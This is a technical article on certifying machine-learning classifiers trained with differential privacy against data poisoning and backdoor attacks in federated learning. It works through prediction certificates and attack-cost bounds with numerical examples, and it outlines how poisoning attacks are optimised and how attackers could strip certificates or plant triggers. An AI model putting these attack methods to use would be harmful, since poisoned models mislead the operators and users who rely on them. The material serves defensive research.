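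The proof does not depend on the unit of data, because it uses only the privacy inequality for adjacent datasets and a chain of k changes that leads from D to D′. It therefore also holds with an instance-level ε and δ, where k counts poisoned instances. Xie and colleagues state the instance-level result as a separate theorem.

The numbers are very different at the instance level, where their airplane-and-bird model has ε = 0.6546 per record and δ = 0.00001. For a photograph with F_A = 0.9 and F_B = 0.1, K is about 1.7, which certifies the prediction against one added record among roughly 10,000 but not against a single flipped label, because that counts as two changes.

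### A worked example

Take the digit classifier again, with ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029, and an image for which F_A = 0.99 and F_B = 0.01. Then e^ε − 1 = 0.8772, and

K = (1/1.2596) · ln(0.8714/0.0117) ≈ 3.4

The certificate holds for up to three changes. After three, F_A is at least 0.147 and F_B is at most 0.085, so the prediction cannot change. After four, the lower bound on F_A is 0.077 and the upper bound on F_B is 0.162, so the two ranges overlap and the proof no longer guarantees the prediction.

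The certificate covers three malicious users when compared with a training run that excludes them. It covers only one when compared with a run in which the same users trained honestly, because replacing an honest user with a malicious one counts as two changes.

The required confidence rises steeply with the number of changes. With two classes, this model's F_A must exceed 78.1% for one change, 92.8% for two, 98.1% for three and 99.7% for four. For five changes, the formula would require a confidence above 100%.

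These figures use average confidences, but the proof works for any score between 0 and 1. One such score is a vote, which is 1 for the class that a model ranks first and 0 for the others. The average vote for a class is the share of models that choose it. If every model gives A a confidence of 0.8 and B a confidence of 0.2, the average confidences give K ≈ 1.1, while the votes, which all go to A, give K ≈ 4.5. Votes are not always better, because a minority of models that narrowly prefer B would lower A's average vote more than its average confidence. Xie and colleagues use votes in an alternative certificate in their appendix, based on Rényi differential privacy, but not in their main theorem.

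### The cap set by δ

Suppose the models were perfectly confident, with F_A = 1 and F_B = 0. Then

K = (1/2ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ)

For the digit classifier this is about 4.5, so under this formula no amount of confidence can certify a prediction against five changes.

This is because δ allows outcomes that never occur on the honest data. The first change can raise F_B from 0 to 0.0029, and each further change can multiply F_B by 1.88 and add another 0.0029. After five changes, the upper bound on F_B is 0.074, and the lower bound on F_A has fallen from 1 to 0.040.

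δ matters much less for less confident predictions. In the example with F_A = 0.99, setting δ to 0 would raise K only from 3.4 to 3.6. But the cap explains why Xie and colleagues could certify the digit model's predictions only up to K ≈ 4. Its best predictions were already close to the formula's limit, so a more confident model would have raised K only slightly.

Xie and colleagues chose δ by a rule of thumb from privacy research, about 1/N^1.1 for N users, which gives 0.0029 for 200 users. The same training run also satisfies differential privacy with a smaller δ and a larger ε. With δ = 0.00001, the Rényi formula used earlier to reproduce the published values gives ε ≈ 1.07. The cap rises to 5.7, but K for the prediction with F_A = 0.99 falls from 3.4 to 2.1. Because the training algorithm satisfies all these pairs of ε and δ at once, an operator can compute K for many values of δ and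 keep the largest.

The figure of 4.5 is a limit of this formula, and the same ε and δ can prove more. The floor under F_A comes from applying the privacy inequality to the confidence in A. But 1 − f_A, the confidence in all other classes together, is also a score between 0 and 1, and it has a ceiling of its own:

1 − F_A(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · (1 − F_A) + δₖ

In the worked example with three changes, this ceiling is 0.085, so F_A stays above 0.915. The formula for K used a floor of 0.147, which is correct but far below what the privacy guarantee implies.

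If the ceiling is below 1/2, class A keeps more than half of the total confidence and no other class can overtake it. Solving for k gives

K = (1/ε) · ln[ (½(e^ε − 1) + δ) / ((1 − F_A)(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

For F_A = 0.99, K rises from 3.4 to about 5.8, and for a perfectly confident model it rises from 4.5 to almost 8. At F_A = 0.99, the prediction is then safe even if two malicious users, rather than one, replace honest ones. The improvement requires no change to the training and no additional models.

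This bound is a special case of the main theorem of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026). The theorem allows negative ε in the privacy inequality, which amounts to bounding the complement of each event, and it uses every pair (ε, δ) that the algorithm satisfies instead of just one.

### When a certified prediction is wrong

The theorem compares the averaged prediction after training on honest data with the averaged prediction after training on poisoned data. It doesn't use the true label, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, if an algorithm ignores its training data and labels every picture "airplane", its predictions are certified against any number of malicious users, but it mislabels every picture of a bird.

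The same can happen with a model that has learned something. If the honest photographs lead almost every model to mistake some unusual bird for an airplane, F_A is high for "airplane" and K is large. The certificate then guarantees that neither a few malicious users nor a few additional honest users with better photographs can correct the mistake, because the proof covers helpful and harmful changes alike.

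Lecuyer and colleagues use two measures to distinguish stability from correctness. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate of the required size. Precision on certified examples is the share of certified predictions that are correct. Xie and colleagues report only certified accuracy, which in their paper also requires both conditions. Precision is more useful to someone running the system on new inputs, who sees K but not the true labels, because it estimates how far to trust a certified prediction.

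A certificate also applies only to the averaged prediction. In the worked example, three changes can raise the expected confidence in B to at most 0.085. A single model could still give B a confidence above 1/2 in up to 17% of training runs, because 0.17 × 1/2 = 0.085. An operator who deploys one private model has a good chance of getting the certified answer on this image, but no guarantee. Getting the guarantee requires keeping many models and averaging them for every prediction.

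### Certifying with data that may be poisoned

The theorem uses F_A and F_B computed on the honest dataset D. But if malicious users have taken part, the operator has only models trained on the poisoned dataset D′ and cannot compute what F_A and F_B would have been without the attack.

The bound is symmetric because if D′ is k changes away from D, then D is k changes away from D′, and the privacy inequality holds in both directions. Xie and colleagues use this symmetry in their proof, calling the two datasets "interchangeable". The operator can therefore compute K from the poisoned models. If K is larger than the number of changes the attacker made, training on the honest data would have given the same averaged prediction.

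Malicious users therefore cannot forge a certificate. If they could change the averaged prediction from A to B and make B confident enough that its K exceeded k, the theorem applied to D′ would imply that the honest prediction was B. This contradicts the assumption that it was A.

Attackers may still be able to destroy a certificate, though. For the earlier image with F_A = 0.99 and K ≈ 3.4, suppose that three changes push F_B up to its ceiling of 0.085. The averaged prediction is still A, as the theorem guarantees. But an operator who computes K from the poisoned models, with confidences of 0.915 and 0.085, gets about 1.9. This is too small to cover the three changes, so the prediction loses its certificate even though it is correct and unaltered. A real attack may not reach the ceiling, but the bound allows it, so a large K on clean data does not ensure that the operator will find a large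 K after an attack.

The operator also has to assume a limit on the number of malicious users, because they can't work out that number from F_A, F_B or K. With K ≈ 3.4, the prediction is certified only against three or fewer malicious users.

### Inputs with a trigger

A backdoor attack changes the training data first and the test input later. Certified prediction allows for only the first of these changes.

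Suppose a clean photograph of a bird has K ≈ 3.4, so up to three changes to the training data cannot alter its prediction. Adding a small triangle in the corner makes it a different input, with its own expected confidences and its own K. If honestly trained models give slightly less confident predictions for this input, with expected confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, its K under the standard formula is about 1.7. Three malicious users might then be able to plant an ordinary backdoor that changes the prediction for the photograph with the triangle, while the certificate for the clean photograph remains true.

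Xie and colleagues compute certified accuracy on clean test images and describe it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, including backdoor attacks. This bound holds for accuracy on clean images, but does not necessarily hold for images that carry a trigger. Their theorem also applies to images with a trigger, as they note, but the operator would need to know the trigger to compute certificates for them in advance.

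The operator can get around this at prediction time by running all the models on each incoming image, unaltered, and computing K for it. If K exceeds the number of changes the attacker made, then by the symmetry of the bound, honest training would have led to the same label for the same image, including any trigger. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest that an application could act only on certified predictions and pass the rest to a person. Under that policy, a backdoor planted by k malicious users could never cause an action that honest training would not have caused. An attacker could still create a lot of work for the person by sending images with triggers.

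Even this does not guarantee that the image with the trigger gets the same label as the clean one, because the trigger alone may cause honestly trained models to misclassify it. Lecuyer and colleagues give the example of a sticker that makes a self-driving car classify a stop sign as a yield sign, which requires no poisoning. If the honestly trained models assign the wrong label with high confidence, the certificate will guarantee that limited poisoning does not change it.

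To rule that out, a proof must also limit the change to the test input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each example's features can move, how far its label can move, and how far the test input can move. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* requires the prediction to stay the same under up to R changes to the training data combined with a shift of at most ρ in the test input. Certified prediction is the case ρ = 0. Certificates for larger ρ need a second source of randomness, usually noise added to the test input, as in PixelDP.

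## Certified attack inefficacy

Attackers rarely care about a single image. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the trigger to work on as many images as possible, and may be satisfied if it works on half. A loss C(θ) measures this success, and is low when the trained model θ does what the attacker wants. The attack inefficacy J is the average of C(θ) over the randomness of training. A certificate of attack inefficacy is a lower bound on J that holds for any attack by k malicious users.

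### Attack cost in centralised training

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved such a floor for models trained on a single central dataset. Their attacker knows the whole dataset, the training algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the algorithm will draw. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records, and chooses the poisoned dataset D′ that minimises

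J(D′) = E[C(M(D′))]

where M is the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues call J the attack cost and give three examples of C. In a label-targeting attack, C is the average loss on a set of examples that carry the attacker's labels. In a parameter-targeting attack, C is half the squared distance between the trained model and a model that the attacker has chosen. In a label-aversion attack, the attacker only wants the model to be wrong, so C is minus the average loss on correctly labelled examples.

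For δ = 0 and a loss that is never negative, they proved that

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

Each changed record can therefore divide the attacker's cost by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the attacker has to change at least seven records to halve the cost, and no finite number of changes can reduce it to zero. When δ is positive, a finite number of changes may be enough to reduce the cost to zero, and the theorem's proof requires C to have an upper bound C̄.

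Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how closely they could approach the lower bound. They attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression, which add noise to either the training objective or the finished model. In their most effective attack, they first solved an easier problem in which the attacker may move every record but is penalized for how far the records move. They then selected the k records that had moved furthest and adjusted those by gradient descent, drawing fresh noise at each step.

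In one test on data from 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker tried to make a classifier with ε = 0.1 label ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. Altering at most 100 records pushed J below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal confidence. Smaller attacks were much less effective. On a synthetic set of 317 points, altering ten points left the parameter-targeting cost at 3.43, while altering all of them reduced it to 1.20.

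In all these experiments, the attacks stayed noticeably above the lower bound. With 100 changes at ε = 0.1, the theorem permits a reduction by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so a gap is unsurprising. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may be too weak, or that the bound may be too low because the proof assumes only that the learner is private.

### The attacker's loss in federated learning

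Xie and colleagues carry the result over to federated learning, with k counting malicious users instead of records. They write out the loss for two attacks. For a backdoor with trigger Δ and target label y*, it is

C(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ + Δ, y*)

where ℓ is the model's loss on one labelled example and the sum runs over n test inputs. In the digit experiments, Δ is a small triangle in the lower right corner and y* is the label "0". C is low when the model confidently labels images with the triangle as zeros.

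Label flipping needs no trigger, so the loss is

C(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, y*)

The attacker wants the digit 1 labelled as 0 and positive tweets labelled as negative. Xie and colleagues also listed the parameter-targeting loss of Ma and colleagues in their workshop paper, but left it out of the CCS version.

The loss includes the trigger, so the lower bound on J applies to images that carry it, unlike certificates computed on clean images. However, computing J(D), the inefficacy on honest data, requires specifying Δ and y*. The theorem covers every way of pursuing the goal they define, from mislabelled data to optimised updates, but an attacker with a different trigger has a different J(D) and a different lower bound.

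### Deriving the floor

The proof follows the same path as the one for expected confidence, except that the loss runs from 0 to C̄ instead of from 0 to 1. The average loss is the integral of the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold a:

J(D) = ∫₀^C̄ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da

If D and D′ differ by k changes, group privacy then gives

J(D) ≤ ∫₀^C̄ (e^(kε) · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)) da
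= e^(kε) · J(D′) + δC̄ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The δ term picks up a factor of C̄ because that is the length of the interval. Dividing by e^(kε) and rearranging gives the certificate:

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D) − δC̄ · (1 − e^(−kε))/(e^ε − 1)

When the right-hand side is negative, the lower bound is 0. Ma and colleagues reach the same expression by applying the one-change inequality k times. The theorem also holds for instance-level privacy, where k is the number of poisoned records.

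In one of the digit models of Xie and colleagues, ε = 0.4344, δ = 0.0029 and C̄ = 0.5. If J(D) = 0.4, two malicious users cannot push the loss below about 0.17, and five cannot push it below about 0.04. Each additional user reduces this lower bound by roughly 35%, plus a little for δ, until it reaches 0 at twelve users.

These counts are based on comparing the attack with a training run that the malicious users never joined. If the attack is instead compared with a run in which they trained honestly, each of them counts as two changes, so two malicious users could reduce the loss to 0.07, and five could reduce it almost to zero.

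### How many malicious users an attack needs

An attacker may want to know how many accounts to create, and a defender how many to worry about. Write c for δC̄/(e^ε − 1). The floor then takes a simpler form:

J(D′) + c ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c)

If the attacker wants to divide J by τ, then J(D′) must be at most J(D)/τ. Substituting that and solving for k gives

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[ (J(D) + c) / (J(D)/τ + c) ]

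Ma and colleagues proved this corollary for records, and Xie and colleagues proved it for users, in slightly different notation. In the example, c is about 0.0027. Halving the loss takes at least two malicious users, and cutting it tenfold takes at least six (the formula gives 5.17). If the malicious users replace honest ones, the theorem's lower bounds fall to one and three.

The corollary gives a lower bound on the number of malicious users an attack needs. Six malicious users may achieve very little in practice, because the proof does not show that an attack matching this bound exists.

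The guarantee is much weaker at the instance level. One of the airplane-and-bird models has ε = 0.3158 per record and δ = 0.00001, so the formula does not rule out an attacker halving the loss with three added records out of roughly 10,000.

### Attacks that only aim to do damage

For label-aversion attacks, C is negative, and it is easier to think about the error E = −C that the attacker wants to increase. The theorem then gives a ceiling:

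E(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · E(D) + δC̄ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The bound suits error rates, since they never exceed 1. The digit model with ε = 0.4344 classifies 88.99% of clean test images correctly on average, so its error rate is about 11%. With C̄ = 1, the upper bound on the error rate is 17% after one change, 27% after two, 42% after three and 65% after four. Random guessing between two digits would have a 50% error rate.

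As with K, bounding the complement can improve the floor for targeted attacks. Applying the ceiling to C̄ − C, the amount by which the attacker's loss falls short of its maximum, gives

J(D′) ≥ C̄ − e^(kε) · (C̄ − J(D)) − δC̄ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Here are the two floors for the example with J(D) = 0.4 and C̄ = 0.5:

| Changes k | Floor from J(D) | Floor from C̄ − J(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.344 |
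| 2 | 0.166 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.027 | 0 |

Both floors are valid, so an operator can use the higher one. The gain is largest when the attack does badly on honest data, as it normally does, and when k is small. Xie and colleagues evaluate only the floor from J(D).

They also state the matching upper bound on J for targeted attacks:

J(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · J(D) + δC̄ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

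or C̄, if that is smaller. They read it as the minimal impact that k attackers have. That reading seems wrong, because the right-hand side is never below J(D), and k malicious users who decide to train honestly have no impact at all. In the example, the bound is above C̄ = 0.5 after a single change, so it adds nothing.

The upper bound limits how quickly honest users can repair a model. Suppose a backdoor is already in place and J is down to 0.02. With the same ε, δ and C̄, one more honest user can raise J to at most 0.032. Private training slows both the planting and the removal of a backdoor for the same reason.

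### A label on one input or an average loss

Certified prediction guarantees that one input's label stays the same up to a definite number of changes, with no guarantee beyond that number. The lower bound on J decreases a little with each malicious user, so an operator who expected two malicious users and got three still has a guarantee, though a weaker one.

J averages over all the test inputs in C, so a decent lower bound on J is compatible with an attack that works perfectly on some images and not at all on others. An operator therefore can't use J to decide whether to trust the label on a particular stop sign.

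Certified prediction also protects only the averaged prediction, whereas J averages the losses of individual models. J therefore gives a guarantee to an operator who trains and deploys a single private model, but it bounds only the expected loss, so an unlucky training run can do worse.

K and the lower bound on J are also useful at different times. An operator can compute K for each incoming image, even if the models are poisoned and the trigger is unknown. The lower bound on J is more useful for planning. It requires J(D) on honest data for an attack goal chosen in advance, and it estimates how much harm a given number of malicious users could do. Once the models have been poisoned, anyone who knows the trigger can measure J(D′) directly and doesn't need the bound.

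Noise also affects the two guarantees differently. It narrows the gap between F_A and F_B that certified prediction needs, whereas the lower bound on J requires only that the attacker's loss on honest data is not already small.

### Models that are robust because they learn nothing

A bad model can therefore easily get a good score. When ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an algorithm that ignores its data and always gives both digits equal confidence has a J of 0.69 under any number of malicious users. By this measure, it scores better than many models that can read digits.

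Real private training shows a milder version of the problem. On the digits, Xie and colleagues got 99.50% clean accuracy at ε = 1.2716 with moderate noise, and 88.99% at ε = 0.4344 with more noise. With three changes, the smaller ε raises the factor e^(−kε) about twelvefold. The added noise may lower J(D) somewhat, by making the model less sure that a one is not a zero, but J(D) would have to fall twelvefold to cancel the gain. The less accurate model therefore gets the stronger certificate. The airplane-and-bird model with ε = 0.3158 is only 61.78% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

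The best reply is that J was meant to bound only the harm an attacker can do. It does not have to measure usefulness as long as researchers report clean accuracy with it, as Xie and colleagues do in their appendix. They can also report the upper bound on the error rate from the same theorem, since it is hard to do well on both bounds with noise alone. The digit model with ε = 0.4344 has an error rate of at most 27% after two changes, while the model that learned nothing has an error rate of 50% before any attack.

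### A loss without an upper limit

The other difficulty affects whether the certificates are valid. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in the specified label. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no C̄ exists.

When δ > 0, the proof needs an upper bound on the attacker's loss. Suppose that on honest data the loss is 400 in one training run out of 1,000 and 0 in all the others, so the expected loss J(D) is 0.4. A δ of 0.0029 allows one malicious user to eliminate outcomes that rare, which could reduce J from 0.4 to 0.

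Xie and colleagues assume that |C(θ)| ≤ C̄ for every model and list a value of C̄ for each experiment. For user-level privacy, C̄ is 0.5 for the digits, 0.2 for the photographs and 1.4 for the tweets. For instance-level privacy, it is 0.5 for the digits and 2 for the photographs. They don't name the loss ℓ or describe any step that would keep it within these limits. If it is cross-entropy, the limits do not hold. A two-class model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69. The loss is highest for the models that best resist the attack, and one that gives the attacker's label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, above every listed value of C̄.

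Fortunately, the repair is simple. Replace C(θ) by C̄ whenever it is larger, and compute J(D) from these truncated values. Truncation is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee still applies and nobody has to retrain anything. The truncated loss is never larger than the original, so a floor under its average is also a floor under the average of the original. (This fails for the upper bound on J, which would apply only to the truncated loss.)

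If the operator truncates cross-entropy at C̄ = 0.5, the floor can't exceed 0.5, which corresponds to about 61% confidence in the attacker's label, so the certificate could never show that an attack had failed. With C̄ = 5 and J(D) = 4, every floor in the table is ten times as high, and after three changes J is still at least 1.07, or 1.25 with the better of the two formulas. Setting C̄ much higher than the typical loss lowers the floor, because the δ term grows with C̄ while J(D) hardly changes.

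C need not be cross-entropy, because only the attacker's training requires a loss with useful gradients. C can be the share of test images on which the attack fails, which is much easier to interpret and has a natural upper limit of C̄ = 1. Suppose honestly trained models give the attacker's label to 10% of images with the trigger, so J(D) = 0.9. With ε = 0.4344 and δ = 0.0029, the lower bound from J(D) limits the expected success rate after two changes to 63%, while the lower bound from C̄ − J(D) limits it to 25%.

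## Estimating a certificate by repeated training

F and J are averages over every model that private training could produce, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a neural network. Xie and colleagues estimate them by running the whole training procedure O times and averaging the results.

### The procedure

To certify the prediction on an input x, the operator does the following.

1. Train O private models on the same data with the same settings, drawing new noise and a new selection of users each time.
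2. Run every model on x and record its confidence in each class.
3. Average the confidences over the O models. The class with the highest average is A, and the runner-up is B.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error from A's average and add it to B's.
5. Put the two adjusted values into the formula for K, along with the ε and δ of a single training run.

The operator uses the same O models for every test input, so only steps 2 to 5 need repeating. For attack inefficacy, the operator computes the attacker's loss on each model, averages the losses to estimate J(D), and puts that estimate into the formula for the floor. In the 2023 experiments, O was 1,000 for certified accuracy and 100 for attack inefficacy.

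### The Hoeffding correction

The margin in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If O independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2Ot²). Setting this equal to a tolerated error probability ψ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/ψ) / (2O))

With O = 1,000 and ψ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.048. For the digit classifier with ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029, an image with average confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 has adjusted values of 0.942 and 0.058. This adjustment lowers K from about 3.4 to about 2.2, so the certificate covers two changes to the data instead of three.

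Training more models raises K only slowly, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. With 10,000 models, K for this image is still only 2.8, and restoring the certificate to three changes would take about 27,000 models.

The correction also limits K to 2.3, because even if all 1,000 models were perfectly confident in A, the adjusted confidences would be 0.952 and 0.048. Xie and colleagues present their main certified-accuracy results without the correction and show corrected results separately, so their figure of K ≈ 4 for this classifier does not account for sampling error.

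Much of that loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for scores that vary as widely as possible, even though scores that average 0.99 can't vary much. As an alternative, Lecuyer and colleagues mention empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the measured variance of the scores. For the image above, such a bound gives a margin of at most 0.023 and a K of at least 2.6.

Using the models' votes can increase the certified K further. If a share p of all possible models prefers another class, the chance that 1,000 models all vote for A is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 1% once p exceeds 0.0046. A unanimous vote therefore gives K ≈ 3.8 at 99% confidence, compared with 2.3 under Hoeffding's inequality.

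The correction for J must be multiplied by C̄ because the loss ranges from 0 to C̄. With 100 runs, ψ = 0.01 and C̄ = 0.5, the correction is 0.076. In the earlier example with J(D) = 0.4 and ε = 0.4344, this lowers the floor after two changes from 0.166 to 0.134. Xie and colleagues report corrected results only for certified accuracy.

### Certifying many inputs at once

An error probability of 1% applies to one bound on one input. The certificate uses a lower bound for A and an upper bound for B, and either can fail, so the combined error probability may be as high as 2ψ. The operator also picks A and B after seeing the models' confidences. Lecuyer and colleagues deal with both problems by requiring the upper and lower bounds for every class to hold simultaneously. With ten classes and 1,000 runs, this raises the margin at 99% confidence from 0.048 to 0.062.

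If each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, on average up to 20 of 2,000 test images could have a false certificate. That may be acceptable for estimating certified accuracy, since it inflates the result by at most one percentage point on average. But all the certificates depend on the same 1,000 models, so their errors are not independent, and one unlucky set of models could produce many false certificates at once.

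To be 99% sure that all 2,000 certificates are correct, the operator can divide ψ by 2,000. Because ψ appears inside a logarithm, the margin grows only from 0.048 to 0.078. This lowers K for the example image to 1.8, so its certificate covers one change instead of two.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that nobody chose the input by looking at the trained models. An attacker with access to them could search for images on which the average is far from the true F. The calculation above doesn't cover such images, however small ψ is.

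### The privacy budget of one run and of O runs

K depends on the ε of a single training run, however many runs the operator uses to estimate F. The theorem compares the distribution of models trained on D with the distribution of models trained on D′, and drawing more samples changes neither.

The number of runs does affect users' privacy. Each run uses their data again, so anyone who sees the results of all O runs learns more about them than from one run. Xie and colleagues apply the basic composition rule and put the total privacy loss at Oε. For the 1,000 models trained on digits, that is about 630, which is too large to provide meaningful privacy.

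They also give an example with a smaller total ε, using the airplane-and-bird photographs. Each run trains for one round with 40 of 200 users and σ = 6, which gives ε = 0.1451. With O = 70 runs, the total is about 10.15. At 80% confidence, they certify predictions against at most about four malicious users (about two if the malicious users replace honest ones).

Noise lowers these models' accuracy on test photographs from 82% to 64%. With only 70 runs, the margin of error at 80% confidence is 0.107, so the models' average confidence on a photograph must be about 88% for it to reach K = 4.

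Mistakenly using 10.15 as the ε in the formula for K would put K below 1 even for a perfectly confident model, so no prediction could be certified.

The total of 10.15 also leaves out δ, which adds up in the same way. Seventy runs at δ = 0.0029 give a total δ of about 0.20, which is 40 times the δ at which an algorithm could publish one random user's data in full.

### A finer composition rule

Adding up the privacy losses of the separate runs greatly overstates the total loss. The Rényi accountant that Xie and colleagues use to combine the rounds within a run would also work across runs. Each of the 70 runs consists of one noisy round, so the accountant can treat them as 70 rounds of a single training process.

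The Rényi formula that reproduces the published ε for the digits gives a total ε of about 1.03 for these 70 rounds, with δ still at 0.0029. The published total has an ε ten times as large and a δ 70 times as large.

Numerical accounting would reduce ε further. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, when the noise σ is large relative to the sampling probability q, a noisy step on a random sample behaves much like a step on all the data with noise σ/q. Here σ/q is 30, so seventy such steps together are equivalent to one step in which a user can shift the result by √70/30, or 0.28 standard deviations. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.6 at δ = 0.0029. Both estimates assume that the server selects each user independently and that one user is added or removed.

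Even with a better composition rule, the guarantee for the larger experiment is too weak to be useful. The experiment trains 1,000 digit models for three rounds each, and the Rényi formula gives a total ε of about 17 for the 3,000 rounds. This is much less than 630, but it still allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than ten million.

The operator can avoid the extra privacy loss by keeping the models and everything computed from them on the trusted server. This includes even averaged predictions and certified accuracies. Both depend on every model used to compute them, so releasing either uses some of the combined privacy budget.

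### The averaged classifier and the deployed model

Rose and Oprea state explicitly that they certify the averaged classifier, not a single model. Xie and colleagues describe prediction with one private model as the case O = 1, with strong privacy but low confidence in the certificate. For a single model, the Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence is 1.5, which exceeds the entire 0-to-1 range of the confidences being estimated, so the bound is uninformative.

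Serving predictions takes far fewer models than certifying them. Similarly, Lecuyer and colleagues note that with noise added to test images, finding the most likely label takes fewer draws of noise than proving that the label is robust.

In the digit example, F_B is at most 0.085 after three changes, and a single model could give the wrong label in up to 17% of training runs. An average over 20 models gives the wrong label only if its confidence in B reaches 0.5, which has a probability of at most 0.1% by Hoeffding's inequality. Releasing those 20 models gives a total ε of about 1.9 by the Rényi formula (12.6 by simple addition). An operator could therefore use many models internally to estimate F and release only a small ensemble, as long as the results of the larger set stay on the server.

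### Asking users to train a thousand times

Retraining takes up nearly all of the time needed to estimate a certificate. On the tweets, Xie and colleagues measured 6.06 seconds per round for ordinary federated averaging and 6.11 seconds with clipping and noise. Once they had the models' outputs, computing the certificates took 0.04 seconds. At three rounds per run, training 1,000 private models one after another would take about five hours on their machine, which had four graphics cards.

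*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* argues that this much computation is often manageable, because certification happens offline and the runs can proceed in parallel. That is true in a data centre and in simulations like these, where one machine plays the server and all the users. In a real federated network, the data are on the users' devices, so the users have to train again for every run. In the digit experiment, 1,000 runs would select each of the 200 users about 300 times. With ten passes over the local data each time, that is 3,000 passes per user, compared with an average of three for a single model. Phone owners seem unlikely to agree to so much extra training for a certificate.

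The users also have to stay the same across the O runs, because the runs should all sample from one distribution. But people join and leave a network of phones all the time. The proof still holds with some turnover, because each arrival or departure counts as a change to the data. With a K of 2 or 3, however, a few departures use up the whole allowance, and the certificate no longer covers any attackers.

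Malicious users gain nothing by behaving differently in each run, provided that no run has more than k of them. In every run, differential privacy keeps the expected confidences within the same distance of their honest values, so the average over the runs stays within that distance too.

Xie and colleagues suggest a more realistic use for practitioners, which is to compare private training algorithms offline before deployment. The operator simulates the network on data it already holds, trains each algorithm many times at the same ε, and chooses the one with the most certified predictions. This needs no cooperation from users and uses none of their privacy budget. However, the resulting values of K apply only to the simulated data. Real users may have more varied data, which would change F_A and F_B, so the comparison can help choose an algorithm but can't certify the deployed system's predictions.

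## Privacy strength and certified accuracy in experiments

An operator comparing private training algorithms must mainly decide how much noise to add. More noise lowers ε, which strengthens the guarantee at a given level of confidence, but also makes the models less confident. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models at each of several noise levels to find the best balance.

Their counts of malicious users refer to users added to or removed from the training data. If malicious users replace honest ones instead, the counts below fall by half.

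### When more noise stops helping

With δ = 0, the formula for K is ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). Adding enough noise to halve ε also brings the confidences F_A and F_B closer together, so K less than doubles. K still rises as long as ln(F_A/F_B) falls by less than half.

With two classes, F_A can drop a fair amount before halving ε stops raising K. The threshold is about 0.91 if F_A starts at 0.99, and 0.75 if it starts at 0.90. Whether the added noise lowers F_A further than that depends on the task and on how much noise there already is.

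With too little noise, δ limits K, the number of changes a prediction can be certified against. When δ = 0.0029, ε must be below about 5.8 for even a perfectly confident prediction to be certified against one change.

The digit experiments cover both extremes. Xie and colleagues divided the MNIST images of zeros and ones evenly among 200 users and trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for three rounds. In each round, 20 selected users made ten passes over their own images. In the table below, clean accuracy is the average for individual models, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula for K with δ = 0.0029.

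| Noise σ | ε | Clean accuracy | Confidence needed against two changes | Highest possible K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 99.66% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 6.9269 | 99.72% | impossible | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.8913 | 99.69% | impossible | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8305 | 99.71% | impossible | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.8504 | 99.59% | 99.99% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8694 | 98.86% | 97.2% | 3.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.6298 | 97.42% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 2.3 | 0.4187 | 89.15% | 84.6% | 6.2 |
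| 3.0 | 0.2808 | 72.79% | 75.9% | 8.4 |

Up to σ = 1, the noise barely reduces accuracy, but the certificates are nearly useless. Raising σ from 1.0 to 1.5 more than halves ε and lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Raising it from 1.8 to 3.0 also more than halves ε, but lowers accuracy by almost 25 points. At σ = 3.0, a prediction needs only 75.9% confidence to withstand two changes, but many predictions no longer reach that level.

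Xie and colleagues certified robustness against the largest number of malicious users (K), about 4, at ε = 0.6298. The same setting gave the highest certified accuracy against two malicious users. On this task, stronger privacy therefore improves certified robustness until model accuracy begins to fall substantially, after which it no longer does.

The best ε depends on the data, and Xie and colleagues suggest tuning it like any other training parameter. If the operator tunes it on the users' own data, malicious users can influence which ε looks best, and the certificate for a single training run doesn't cover that choice. Tuning on public data avoids this problem.

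### Photographs and tweets

The CIFAR experiment used photographs from two classes, airplanes and birds, and again had 200 users. Training took a single round with 40 of those users, starting from a network that Xie and colleagues had already trained on other photographs without differential privacy.

The largest K here came at ε = 0.1451, less than a quarter of the best value for digits. Individual models at that setting were right 64.36% of the time, compared with 81.90% without noise. The best ε for certifying against two malicious users was 0.2444, with 73.07% accuracy.

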